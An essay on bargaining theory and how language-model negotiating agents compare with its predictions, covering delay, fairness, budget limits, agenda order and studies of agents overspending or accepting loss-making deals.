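A seller can screen buyers by making an offer that one kind of buyer accepts and another refuses. A buyer can also signal a low value by holding out, since a buyer with less to gain loses less money by waiting. Some delay can therefore be rational. The relevant prediction is now a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each party acts optimally given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other's behaviour.

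When both parties have private information, some worthwhile trades may fail altogether. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) cites Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's classic result that, in general, no voluntary procedure can both guarantee efficient trade and give the parties a reason to report their values truthfully.

### Predictions for language-model agents

The theory makes several predictions about agents that understand the game and want only the payoff the experimenter assigns them:

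- They agree in the first round, or soon afterwards if one side has private information.
- The more patient side gets more. The first proposer also has an advantage, unless a deadline reverses it.
- Neither side accepts a deal that is worse than walking away.
- Wording alone does not change the division. A message matters only if it gives the other side credible information.

*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* and the benchmark GLEE, both from 2024, were early efforts to study bargaining by language models. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) describes GLEE's version of Rubinstein's game. The players take turns proposing how to divide a sum, with optional messages, and the instructions describe the loss of value over time as inflation. If time runs out, both players get nothing.

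### A test in a supply chain

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested all of these predictions in one setting. A seller produces goods for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for $60. They negotiate the order size and the total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers the two equally likely. Joint profit is highest when the order equals average demand, at roughly $2,160 if that average is 80 units and $960 if it is 40.

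Both agents know both discount factors. If they do not agree within ten rounds, both get nothing. They can write messages alongside their offers. Their instructions require them to reject any deal that loses money, but don't specify which contract to propose or how to draw conclusions from the other side's offers. In the main experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba each negotiated against a copy of itself, in 2,160 negotiations overall. The flagship models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

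The agents agreed in 98.9% of the negotiations and realized 95.4% of the possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the Bayesian benchmark. Once Liang and Xu discounted the gains for delay, the agents kept only 66.2% of the surplus, against 96.4% in the benchmark.

| | Agreed | Rounds | Surplus realized | Surplus after discounting | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
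| Flagship models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Bayesian benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | none |

The stronger models found better contracts but took longer to agree on them, so after discounting they did no better than the weak ones. Part of the delay seems to come from poor opening offers. Sellers who went first proposed an average of 60.5 units, which is about halfway between the two levels of demand and wrong for both kinds of buyer, whereas the benchmark seller screens the buyers. Buyers who went first made much better opening offers, proposing an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low.

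An agent could also profit from the delay it caused. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did when the roles were reversed, and earned $931 compared with GPT-5-mini's $680. In Rubinstein's model, the parties would anticipate such stubbornness and settle immediately at a price that reflected it.

Each round took seconds, so the cost of delay was only a number in the instructions. The agents still took it into account. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the instructions, the average negotiation in the comparable setting lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02. The 66.2% figure measures how well agents pursue a stated objective, and a company whose costs do not rise with each exchange of messages would lose much less.

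### Patience and the first offer

The more patient side got a larger share of the surplus, but less than the theory predicts. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, the buyer's benchmark share was about 13%, but the buyer agents got 40.2%. With the discount factors reversed, the benchmark share was about 91%, and the buyer agents got 70.9%. All nine models divided the surplus more equally than the benchmark.

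Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share to patience, but the four factors they analyzed explain only about 15% of the total variation. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer's average share was 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Rubinstein's model doesn't account for these differences, because the instructions and payoffs were the same.

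More patient buyers also paid lower prices in a study of more than 25 million negotiations between people on eBay, according to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026).

A competition based on GLEE gives a second measure of how strongly patience affects bargaining. Srivastava and Aglan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered a rule-based program and estimated the smallest share its opponents would accept. In one typical setting, with the program's discount factor at 0.95, the median threshold for opponents identified as software was about 51% when their discount factor was 1 (no loss from waiting) and 28% when it was 0.8. Rubinstein's formula for talks without a deadline gives 100% and 17%. These games had a known last round, so the comparison is rough, but the thresholds clearly vary less with patience than the formula predicts. In the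 paper's simulations, a version of the program that demanded its equilibrium share and one that always proposed an equal split both did badly.

The first proposer had almost no advantage in Liang and Xu's experiment. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they made the first offer and 52.8% when they did not. Rubinstein's formula, which assumes full information and no deadline, predicts a difference of about 8 percentage points, averaged over the four combinations of discount factors. But the agents knew they had at most ten rounds, and this deadline favours the agent due to propose last. When both discount factors are 0.9, the deadline reverses the predicted advantage. The small difference is therefore only weak evidence against the theory.

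### Bad deals and the effect of words

Loss-making deals were almost entirely a problem of weaker models. GPT-4o-mini was involved in such deals in 36.2% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. Neither is a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem at length before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only reasoning model in the baseline group, had a rate of 2.9%. In about four-fifths of these deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than its expected revenue. Sellers had an easier check, because they only had to compare the payment with the cost.

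Liang and Xu repeated the experiment with numerical offers only, to test whether messages affect the outcome. Agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the surplus realized before discounting fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. The split did not change detectably for five of the nine models. The buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini and fell for two of Google's models. Some of these changes may be compatible with the theory, since messages can reveal information about demand. But most of the differences between providers remained without messages, so persuasive language cannot be their main cause.

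### Prices close to the middle

In simpler price negotiations, Miceli-Barone and colleagues found agreements close to the Nash solution when both sides had complete information. Their agents bargained over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and the seller submitted an offer and a message at the same time. If the buyer offered at least what the seller asked, they traded at the midpoint of the two offers. Reservation prices always left room for a deal, and there was no penalty for delay before the last round.

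The experiment covered Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B, with 320 trials each. When both agents knew both reservation prices, every model's average price differed from the midpoint by at most 7% of the surplus, and GPT-5.5's average was almost exactly at the midpoint.

When only one agent knew both prices, the other did better. Uninformed buyers got between 58% and 70% of the surplus, and uninformed sellers between 62% and 68%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent made more ambitious offers and the informed one conceded towards them. They consider this the opposite of what game theory predicts. But the theoretical results they cite rely on take-it-or-leave-it offers or costly delay, while in their game offers are simultaneous and delay costs nothing. The finding still shows that the agents failed to profit from better information.

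The informed agents also failed to profit from dishonesty. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 meant withholding information without lying. In the trials with one informed agent, the average scores were between 1.01 and 1.26, which indicates misleading claims more often than outright lies. These ratings call for some caution because GPT-5.2 is a language model and was one of the five under test.

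Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, studied how agents move from opening offers to a deal. Buyer and seller agents negotiated over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People in the same situation settled at a median of $230,000, midway between those limits. Of the four small OpenAI models tested, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the entire surplus. o4-mini settled at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500. With three of the models, sellers often revealed their reservation price early, against instructions.

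People tended to hold their position, concede quickly over a short stretch and then hold firm again, whereas GPT-4.1-mini's buyers conceded at a steady pace throughout. Removing natural language changed the median prices by no more than $500, so here, too, prices depended mostly on the numerical offers.

Shah and colleagues varied the agents' bargaining power by describing time pressure and outside alternatives. Three of the four models reached the same median price whether the seller was in a strong or a weak position. The fourth, o4-mini, got more for the weak seller ($235,000) than for the strong one ($226,300) when it had background information about the house. Liang and Xu's agents did respond to patience, but their instructions stated it as a discount factor and included the payoff formula. Their models were also stronger, so we can't tell from the two experiments whether the explicit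 instructions or the stronger models made the difference.

### A single offer

With only one round, Rubinstein's game becomes the ultimatum game. One player proposes a division of a sum, the other accepts or rejects it, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. If both care only about money, the responder accepts any positive amount and the proposer keeps almost everything. In experiments with people, proposers offer slightly more than 40% of the sum on average, and the most common offer is half.

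Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, gave the game to six models, mostly small or older ones, with sums from $10 to $10,000. They asked each model for an offer and, separately, for the smallest share it would accept.

| Model | Average offer | Average minimum share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
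| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The averages don't show how much the description of the game affected offers. Llama 3.3 70B offered more than 90% of a $10 sum when it played for itself against another AI, but only about 20% when it advised a human. The payoffs were the same, so an agent that cared only about money would change its offer only if it expected the responder to behave differently. Four of the models also became less generous as the sum grew.

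Generosity can be rational if the responder might reject a low offer, and many of the models gave this reason. But it explains why Llama 3.3 70B offered 44%, when it would itself accept 10%, only if the model expected others to be much more demanding. An offer of 62% or 68% is even harder to justify, since even a responder who insists on equality would accept 50%. Some explanations wrongly described the game as zero-sum, although both players lose if an offer is rejected. Others recommended tit-for-tat, which is a strategy for repeated games, but this game was played only once.

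### Miscalculation or fairness

An agent can depart from the equilibrium because it cannot work out the best action or because its training has taught it to favour equal divisions. A calculator or a stronger model may fix the first problem, but the second may persist however well the agent calculates. Either problem could produce an average share closer to one half than the theory predicts. If the predicted share is 13%, for example, random errors can raise the share further than they can lower it, so they too can pull the average towards one half.

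Loss-making deals are the clearest case of miscalculation. Fairness gives an agent no reason to accept a loss, and Liang and Xu's instructions prohibited doing so. The agent may have overlooked the instruction rather than got the sum wrong, but either way it failed to check the deal. These deals were concentrated in the two non-reasoning models, which also suggests miscalculation, although those models were among the oldest in the experiment.

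When Liang and Xu let GPT-5.2 reason for longer, it reached agreement sooner, but the buyer's share of the surplus did not change significantly. If the split had resulted mainly from a calculation that GPT-5.2 lacked time to finish, longer reasoning should have changed it. This evidence comes from one model and does not show whether the cause is a fairness norm or some other habit.

Srivastava and Aglan report that in one group of games in the GLEE competition, opponents accepted 83% of opening offers of exactly half, but only 61% of opening offers of 48%. A norm or a simple rule of thumb would produce such a jump at the equal split, but a small error in calculating the value of waiting would not. The opponents included people and rule-based programs as well as language models, so the jump cannot be attributed to language models alone.

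Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train the small model Qwen3-8B to bargain for profit. Training it as a buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus in the condition it was trained on, so its earlier moderation was not a fixed limit on its ability. In one run that trained the seller instead, the average price rose above the untrained buyer's reservation price. The buyer was then accepting losses, which was a bargaining failure rather than generosity.

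A more direct test would tell the proposer that the responder is a program that accepts every positive offer, so that fear of rejection no longer justifies giving away 40%. Asking the proposer to calculate the payoff-maximizing offer before it plays would then show whether it knows the answer and chooses otherwise. Responders are easier to interpret, because refusing a positive amount in a single ultimatum game always costs money, whatever the proposer believes. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) presented models with a range of unfair splits and in some cases told them to maximize their payoff. A refusal may express a preference unless the model was given that instruction, in which case it is a mistake.

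In familiar games, a model may also recall the published results instead of reasoning about the payoffs. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that language models reproduce textbook solutions to well-known games, and proposes rewording a game to see whether the behaviour changes. Araujo and Uhlig found offers ranging from 7.5% to 67.9%, which counts against the general claim because the textbook solution is close to zero. Rewording is still a useful check. If the ultimatum game is presented as a dispute over shipping costs with identical payoffs, an agent that calculates should make the same offer, but one that has memorized the game may not.

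## Payment limits and the order of the agenda

In the alternating-offers game, the parties divide a surplus of known size. When a buyer and a seller negotiate a quantity as well as a price, they also decide how large the surplus is, and the buyer's budget affects both its size and its division. Hu and Rocheteau (2020) analysed this problem in *Bargaining under Liquidity Constraints*. A liquidity constraint is a limit on what a party can pay now, due to either a lack of cash or a borrowing limit. One of their examples is a firm short of cash negotiating hours and pay with a worker.

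### How a cap bends the frontier

The buyer gets utility u(q) from a quantity q of a divisible good, which costs the seller c(q) to produce. The buyer pays p, which cannot exceed its budget z. The buyer gains u(q) − p and the seller gains p − c(q), so unspent money keeps its full value for the buyer. Without a deal, both gains are zero. Each additional unit is worth less to the buyer and costs the seller more than the last, so the total gain is largest at a single quantity.

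Suppose that u(q) = 2√q and c(q) = q²/2. The total gain is largest at q = 1, where it equals 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the buyer has plenty of money, the parties trade one unit and use the payment to divide the gain. Each unit of money paid moves one unit of gain from the buyer to the seller, so the Pareto frontier is a straight line. With equal bargaining power, the Nash and proportional solutions both give each side 0.75, and the buyer pays 1.25.

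If the buyer has only 0.8 to spend, the seller can gain at most 0.3 from selling a whole unit. The seller can gain more only if they trade less, which lowers production costs, but the buyer loses more than the seller saves. At a quantity of 0.5, for example, the buyer loses 1.41 per unit of a small further cut and the seller saves 0.5, so the buyer loses about 2.8 for every 1 the seller gains. The frontier is straight until the seller's gain reaches 0.3 and bends after that.

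On the bent part of the frontier, raising the seller's gain by one unit lowers the buyer's by more than one, so the Nash solution gives more to the buyer. The proportional solution, however, keeps the ratio of their gains fixed.

### What the buyer gets for its money

When the cap binds, the buyer spends its whole budget under both solutions, and the only question is how much it gets in return. Let w be the buyer's bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and let u′(q) and c′(q) be the buyer's value and the seller's cost for a small additional unit. Under the Nash solution, the quantity satisfies

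z = [1 − s(q)]·u(q) + s(q)·c(q), where s(q) = w·u′(q) / [w·u′(q) + (1 − w)·c′(q)].

Here s(q) is the buyer's share of the total gain. It equals w at the best quantity and is larger at any smaller quantity, where u′ exceeds c′. Under the proportional solution the buyer's share is always w, so

z = (1 − w)·u(q) + w·c(q).

With equal bargaining power, the buyer's Nash share in the example is 1/(1 + q^1.5), and the two equations become z = 2.5q²/(1 + q^1.5) and z = √q + q²/4.

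| Buyer's budget | Nash: quantity | Nash: buyer's gain | Nash: seller's gain | Proportional: quantity | Proportional: gain of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| 1.25 or more | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Under the proportional solution, both parties gain more as the budget grows. Under the Nash solution, the buyer's gain is largest, at 0.953, with a budget of about 0.42. It is 0.95 with a budget of 0.46 and only 0.75 with a budget of 1.25. A larger budget increases the total gain but reduces the buyer's share of it. As the quantity approaches 1, the total hardly grows while the share keeps falling, so the buyer's gain shrinks.

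### The advantage of having less money

A buyer with 1.25 who expects the Nash solution should therefore bring only about a third of its money. This would raise its own gain by 0.20 and lower the seller's from 0.75 to 0.31. Hu and Rocheteau prove more generally that if the seller has some bargaining power, the buyer chooses a budget too small to buy the best quantity, even when it can borrow for free.

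Which solution creates the larger total gain can depend on whether the buyer's budget is fixed. With a fixed budget of 0.46, the total gain is 1.29 under the Nash solution and 0.88 under the proportional solution. If the buyer can choose its budget at no cost, it brings 0.42 under the Nash solution, for a total gain of 1.26, and 1.25 under the proportional solution, for a total gain of 1.5.

A buyer with 1.25 can also keep the money and get the same favourable deal by convincing the seller that it has only 0.42. The seller can't easily check this claim, because a bank statement doesn't rule out money held elsewhere. A seller who understands the incentive will doubt any such claim, even a true one, so a buyer who really has little money may need a payment account with a hard limit that the seller can verify. Under the proportional solution, the buyer has no reason to understate its budget.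 Claiming to have 0.46, for example, would reduce its gain from 0.75 to 0.44. Whether language-model buyers hide their budgets is an empirical question.

### One package or many slices

Hu and Rocheteau also describe a negotiation that can lead to either solution. They divide the best quantity into N equal slices, and the parties negotiate over one slice per round using Rubinstein's alternating offers. Each refusal carries a small risk that the round ends without a deal and the parties move on to the next slice. Earlier deals stand, and the money spent on them can't be used in later rounds.

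As the risk of breakdown approaches zero, each round leads to a Nash solution whose disagreement point is what the parties would get if that round failed. With one slice, this is the ordinary Nash solution. As the number of slices grows without limit, the outcome approaches the proportional solution.

Suppose a buyer with a budget of 0.8 negotiates over two slices of 0.5, one at a time. The buyer can afford the price that splits the first slice's surplus equally, so the cap does not bind. It pays 0.77, and each party gains 0.64. In the second round, the buyer spends its remaining 0.03 on another 0.04 units. The final gains are 0.67 for the buyer and 0.65 for the seller, compared with 0.89 and 0.54 when they negotiate everything at once. The buyer cannot do better by refusing the first slice, because it would then face the same negotiation over the second.

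Slicing helps the seller because the cap distorts the division only in the round when the money runs out, and thinner slices leave less at stake in that round. When the cap binds, a buyer who can choose the number of slices therefore chooses a single package, while a seller who can choose it picks infinitely many slices. With infinitely many slices, the seller sells less (0.53 units instead of 0.72 in the example) but gets a higher price per unit.

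With only a few thick slices, a buyer may still gain more by bringing less money. With two slices, a buyer with 0.46 cannot pay half the surplus even on the first slice, yet it gains 0.95. With four slices, a buyer who brings only 0.14 spends it all on one slice and gains 0.86, more than the 0.75 it would gain by bringing 1.25. In a similar example by Hu and Rocheteau with nine slices, the buyer's best budget falls from nearly 1.5 to about 0.25 when the interest rate on borrowed money rises from zero to 10%.

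The result also gives the proportional solution a stronger foundation. Unlike the solution itself, the outcome of the sliced game does not depend on the units in which each party's utility is measured. The parties' gains end up in a fixed ratio when measured in money, because they pay in money.

Who benefits from gradual bargaining depends on which side of the trade the parties divide. *Gradual Bargaining in Decentralized Asset Markets* (Rocheteau, Hu and colleagues, 2018) uses a related model in which the parties divide the assets instead of the good they are exchanged for, and finds that gradual negotiation is best for the owner of the assets. A buyer who can insist on spending its money a little at a time may therefore turn the seller's tactic to its own advantage.

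### If the seller cannot see the budget

When both parties know the budget, as they have so far, the seller can get the proportional outcome with only two packages of well-chosen sizes. For a buyer with 0.46, the first package should contain 0.80 units and the last 0.20, the amount the buyer would get under the proportional solution. If the first round fails, only 0.20 units remain for sale, and the buyer would pay its entire 0.46 for them. This weakens the buyer's position in the first round, and it ends up with a gain of 0.44.

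But the plan works only for that budget. A buyer who brings 0.09 can still get the 0.20 units and gains 0.81. A buyer who expects the two packages would therefore bring less money, and the seller would have to redesign them. Hu and Rocheteau show that if the seller has to set the agenda before seeing the budget, no agenda with a finite number of packages is an equilibrium. Continuous slicing is an equilibrium because it produces the proportional solution for every budget, which removes the buyer's reason to bring less.

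This result only partly addresses hidden budgets, because the seller in the model learns the budget when the talks begin. A seller that never learns the budget has to infer it from the buyer's offers, and a buyer with plenty of money may refuse good offers to look poor. The model then no longer implies the correspondence between agendas and solutions, and trades can be delayed or fail, as they can when a buyer's valuation is private.

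### If the good cannot be sliced

Aruna cannot sell her house one room at a time to protect herself from Mohan's budget. Mohan, who values the house at £70,000, gains £10,000 under the Nash solution if he has at least £60,000 to spend. His gain grows as his budget falls from £60,000 towards Aruna's reservation price of £50,000. Below £50,000, he cannot buy the house and gains nothing. He therefore has an even stronger incentive to have or claim a small budget than he would with a divisible good, but he also loses more if that budget is too small.

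The proportional solution does not help Aruna either. With a budget of £55,000, Mohan cannot pay a price that gives them equal gains, and £55,000 comes closest. The two solutions differ again only if the parties accept a lottery. Under the Nash solution, Mohan would pay £55,000 for a 94% chance of getting the house, while under the proportional solution he would pay the same amount for a 92% chance, giving each party an expected gain of about £9,200. Few people would buy a house by lottery, but sellers of consulting hours, computing time or grain can divide what they sell much more easily.

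Even with divisible goods, slicing may have drawbacks that the model leaves out. In the equilibrium of the sliced game, the parties never waste an opportunity to trade. *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which people negotiated over several issues, and being able to make price offers on combinations of issues was critical for reaching agreement. A seller who insists on separate deals may get a better price but reach fewer agreements.

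### A test with people

In *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2021) tested the two solutions directly. They had 150 students at the University of California, Irvine, bargain in pairs over a quantity and a payment in tokens. Buyers had 30, 60 or 315 tokens, depending on the group. Each student remained a buyer or a seller for 30 rounds of up to two minutes, with a new randomly chosen partner each round. On-screen sliders showed what both parties would earn from any proposal. With 315 tokens, the cap did not bind, and buyers got half the total gain. Duffy and colleagues used this result to set bargaining power to one half in their predictions for the smaller budgets.

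| Buyer's tokens | Buyer's average gain | Nash prediction | Proportional prediction | Seller's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.1 | 54.4 | 26.0 | 25.1 |
| 60 | 42.1 | 58.2 | 41.7 | 40.7 |
| 315 | 51.1 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.0 |

The buyers gained more when they had more money, and the averages were close to the proportional solution. The Nash solution would fit them only if the buyer's bargaining power fell from 0.5 to 0.31 with 60 tokens and to 0.15 with 30, and there is no theoretical reason for it to fall.

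But these results do not support the slicing explanation. The participants could propose any quantity at once, so they were negotiating over a single package, for which the sliced game predicts the Nash solution. They could also make offers at any time, whereas the parties in the game take turns. With equal bargaining power, the proportional solution is also the best deal that gives both sides equal earnings, and Navarro and Veszteg found the same preference for equal earnings in negotiations without a payment limit. Duffy and colleagues doubt that a desire for fairness explains their results, because both sides opened by demanding more than half and moved toward equality only as they bargained. But people can open with high demands and still regard an equal split as the natural place to stop.

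Tight budgets made agreement slower and slightly less likely. Pairs with 30 tokens exchanged an average of 11.4 proposals per round and reached agreement in 89% of negotiations, compared with 4.9 proposals and 94% for pairs with 315 tokens. The participants knew the budgets, so the experiment does not show whether buyers would have lied about them.

### A joint budget for public projects

The agenda also matters when the parties spend a common budget on shared goods. A town council might divide its money among a park, a library and a road. The members can settle all three in one agreement or decide on one project at a time. If they decide on one at a time, they can build each project as soon as they agree on it or wait until they have agreed on all three.

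Cardona (2000), in *Multi-Issue Bargaining under Budget-Constraints*, analysed these choices in a game of alternating offers in which a randomly chosen player makes each proposal. Each player's utility is the sum of separate utilities from the projects, so the projects compete for money but are not complements. If the players must reach a complete agreement before anything is built, the game generally has several equilibrium outcomes, whether they negotiate over all the projects together or one after another. If they carry out each project as soon as they agree on it, the outcome is generally unique. Cardona notes that uniqueness is necessary but not sufficient for efficiency in this model.

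The key factor is therefore when the agreements take effect, and negotiating one project at a time is not enough. A plausible reason is that even after the council agrees on the park, a member can hold it up until it is built to get more money for the library. Whether this works depends on what everyone expects the others to do next, so different expectations can support different outcomes. Once the park is built, nobody can threaten to block it, and the money spent on it is no longer available for anything else.

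Players may also delay agreement so that they can settle several issues together. *Delays and Partial Agreements in Multi-Issue Bargaining* (Acharya and Ortner, 2012) studies two players who can settle one issue now and another only later. If each player cares more about a different issue, they may leave the first open until the second can be negotiated, so that they can trade concessions. If the rules allow partial agreements, the players never leave an issue completely unresolved.

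When some of the money can go to private uses, the order of decisions can determine how much the group spends on the shared good. *On the optimality of bargaining outcomes in the Collective-Particularistic multilateral bargaining game* (Cardona and Rubí-Barceló, 2012) models a committee that divides a fixed budget between a collective good and private payments to its members. Unspent money is worth nothing to the committee. A randomly chosen member makes a proposal, which passes if enough members vote for it.

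Suppose there are seven members, four votes are enough, and each member's utility is 5 times their private payment plus the square root of the spending on the collective good. If each round of delay reduces utility by 10%, the proposer spends 16% of the budget on the collective good, pays three other members 10% each for their votes, and keeps 54%. Spending 49% on the collective good would be best for the committee as a whole, but the proposer needs only four votes and has no reason to consider what the good is worth to the other three members.

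If the committee first decides how much to spend on the collective good and then divides the rest, it chooses 49%. At the first stage no member knows who will propose the private payments, so each expects a seventh of the remainder and all prefer the same amount. This solution depends on the members being alike, because they will disagree at the first stage too if some of them value the collective good less or dislike it.

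The analysis would also change if projects could not be partly funded. Cardona's players decide how much money each project gets, but a council usually cannot build part of a bridge. In the whole-unit version of the running example, the agents can buy only two units in total, so funding a unit of A immediately rules out the plan with two units of C. Indivisible projects can also produce ties, as in that example, and carrying out agreements immediately does not remove them.

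The committee in both models knows how much money it has, but if members bring their own money, they may be able to hide some of it. In the original running example, agent 1 has 1.2 and agent 2 has 0.8, and the Nash solution gives agent 1 a utility of 1.40. Suppose agent 1 claims to have only 0.64. The agents then appear to have 1.44 between them, and the Nash solution spends all of it on C, giving each agent 0.96. Agent 1 then spends the hidden 0.56 on A, its favourite, for a total of 1.52. Agent 2 gets 0.96 instead of 1.20, but has no reason to refuse the deal because it could get only 0.8 alone. Agent 2 cannot gain from the same trick, because it already has the smaller budget and each unit it pays into the pool is worth 1.5 to it, compared with 1 if spent on B. An agreement that covered all of agent 1's later spending would remove the incentive to hide money, but only if agent 2 could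 observe that spending.

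## Whether language-model agents keep to their budgets and keep them private

In the classical models, no agent can spend more than its budget. For a language-model agent, the only safeguard is often an instruction in its prompt. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told the buyer agents in *The Automated but Risky Game*, "Only accept the deal if it's within budget; otherwise, reject the offer." The agent has to apply this instruction throughout the negotiation, compare the price with the budget correctly and hold its position when the seller argues. If it fails, it can agree to a price that its owner cannot pay.

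A buyer's agent can fail by overspending, accepting a deal that is worse than no deal, or revealing the buyer's budget. Suppose Mohan sends an agent to negotiate for Aruna's house, which he values at £70,000. If he has £55,000 and the agent agrees to £60,000, it overspends, although Mohan would gain from the deal if he had the money. If he has £80,000 and the agent agrees to £72,000, the price is within his budget but leaves him worse off than no deal. If the agent tells Aruna about the £80,000, it breaks neither limit but gives her a reason to ask for more. Many experiments use one number as both the buyer's budget and reservation price, which makes it impossible to distinguish overspending from accepting a bad deal.

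### Overspending in free conversation

Zhu and colleagues had nine models bargain over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and property. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget was 120% of the retail price, 100% of it, the midpoint between the retail price and the wholesale cost, the wholesale cost, or 80% of the wholesale cost. With the lowest budget, any deal is above the buyer's budget, below the seller's cost, or both.

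| Model | Rate of exceeding the budget as buyer | Rate of selling below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

Buyers overspent only with the three budgets below the retail price. Most sellers were more likely to sell at a loss when the buyer's budget was below the wholesale cost. The seller o4-mini did so only at this budget level, and only occasionally.

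Some buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named a firm minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. These deadlocks were most common among weaker models with low budgets. They do less harm than overspending because they leave both sides where they would be without a deal, but the agent has again failed to detect that no acceptable deal is available.

Buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts. The gap between the highest and lowest average discount was nearly 9% of the retail price. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. But buyers with ample budgets also tended to accept any price below their limit, despite instructions to get the lowest price possible. The prompt did not include the product's value to the buyer, and the agents seem to have used the budget instead.

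GPT-4o extracted the current price from each conversation and classified whether the buyer had accepted it. Some of the recorded breaches may be errors, because a price mentioned in a conversation can be an offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market.

### Offers that a program can check

Dirk Bergemann and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Their agents use separate commands to make, accept and reject offers, and can send free text with these commands. Each side has a private limit. In 400 of the 600 listings some price suits both sides, and in the other 200 the right outcome is no deal. Five models from 2025 negotiated over every listing in every pairing, a total of 15,000 negotiations.

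When a good deal was possible, every model broke its own limit in less than 1% of negotiations. When none was possible, buyers did so in at most 0.4% of negotiations, and sellers in 0% (o3) to 2.3% (GPT-4.1). As buyers, o3 and GPT-4.1 broke their limits much less often than in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The separate commands may not be the only reason, because the prompt also told the agents to recall their limit and calculate their utility before each decision.

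Almost all the seller breaches by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came against o3, one of five buyers they faced. Against o3, they sold at a loss in 11.5% and 9.5%, respectively, of the negotiations that should have ended without a deal. o3 conceded more slowly than any other buyer, which may have put more pressure on them. Tests against only accommodating opponents may therefore underestimate how often an agent will breach its budget.

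### Training an agent to walk away

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They first used supervised training to teach the models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. The table shows the clearest effects, all from the seller's role.

| Result | Opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
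|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B: loss-making deals when no good deal exists | GPT-4.1 | 4.00% | 0.50% | 4.00% |
| 8B: loss-making deals when no good deal exists | o3-mini | 4.00% | 0.25% | 6.50% |
| 14B: deals reached when a good one exists | GPT-4.1 | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 14B: deals reached when a good one exists | o3-mini | 94.5% | 41.0% | 95.5% |

The 8B seller learned from imitation to walk away from bad deals, but the 14B seller, which had rarely made bad deals before, began to walk away from more than half of the good ones. Reinforcement learning reversed both effects. It also erased the large gain that imitation had produced in the models' share of the surplus.

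Bergemann and colleagues trace the reversal to the reward. A profitable deal earned the agent its share of the surplus, while walking away and selling at a loss both earned zero. An agent unsure whether an offer met its limit would therefore earn at least as much by accepting as by walking away. In their formal model, breaking the limit has a utility of minus infinity, as in the classical theory, but the reward contained no such penalty. They propose adding a penalty, though one that is too large might make agents refuse good deals again.

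### Newer models and a stricter test

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which each of 13 models negotiated a price 1,800 times against simulated opponents. A program with fixed rules made the opponents' decisions, and GPT-5.2 only put them into words. In a third of the negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides.

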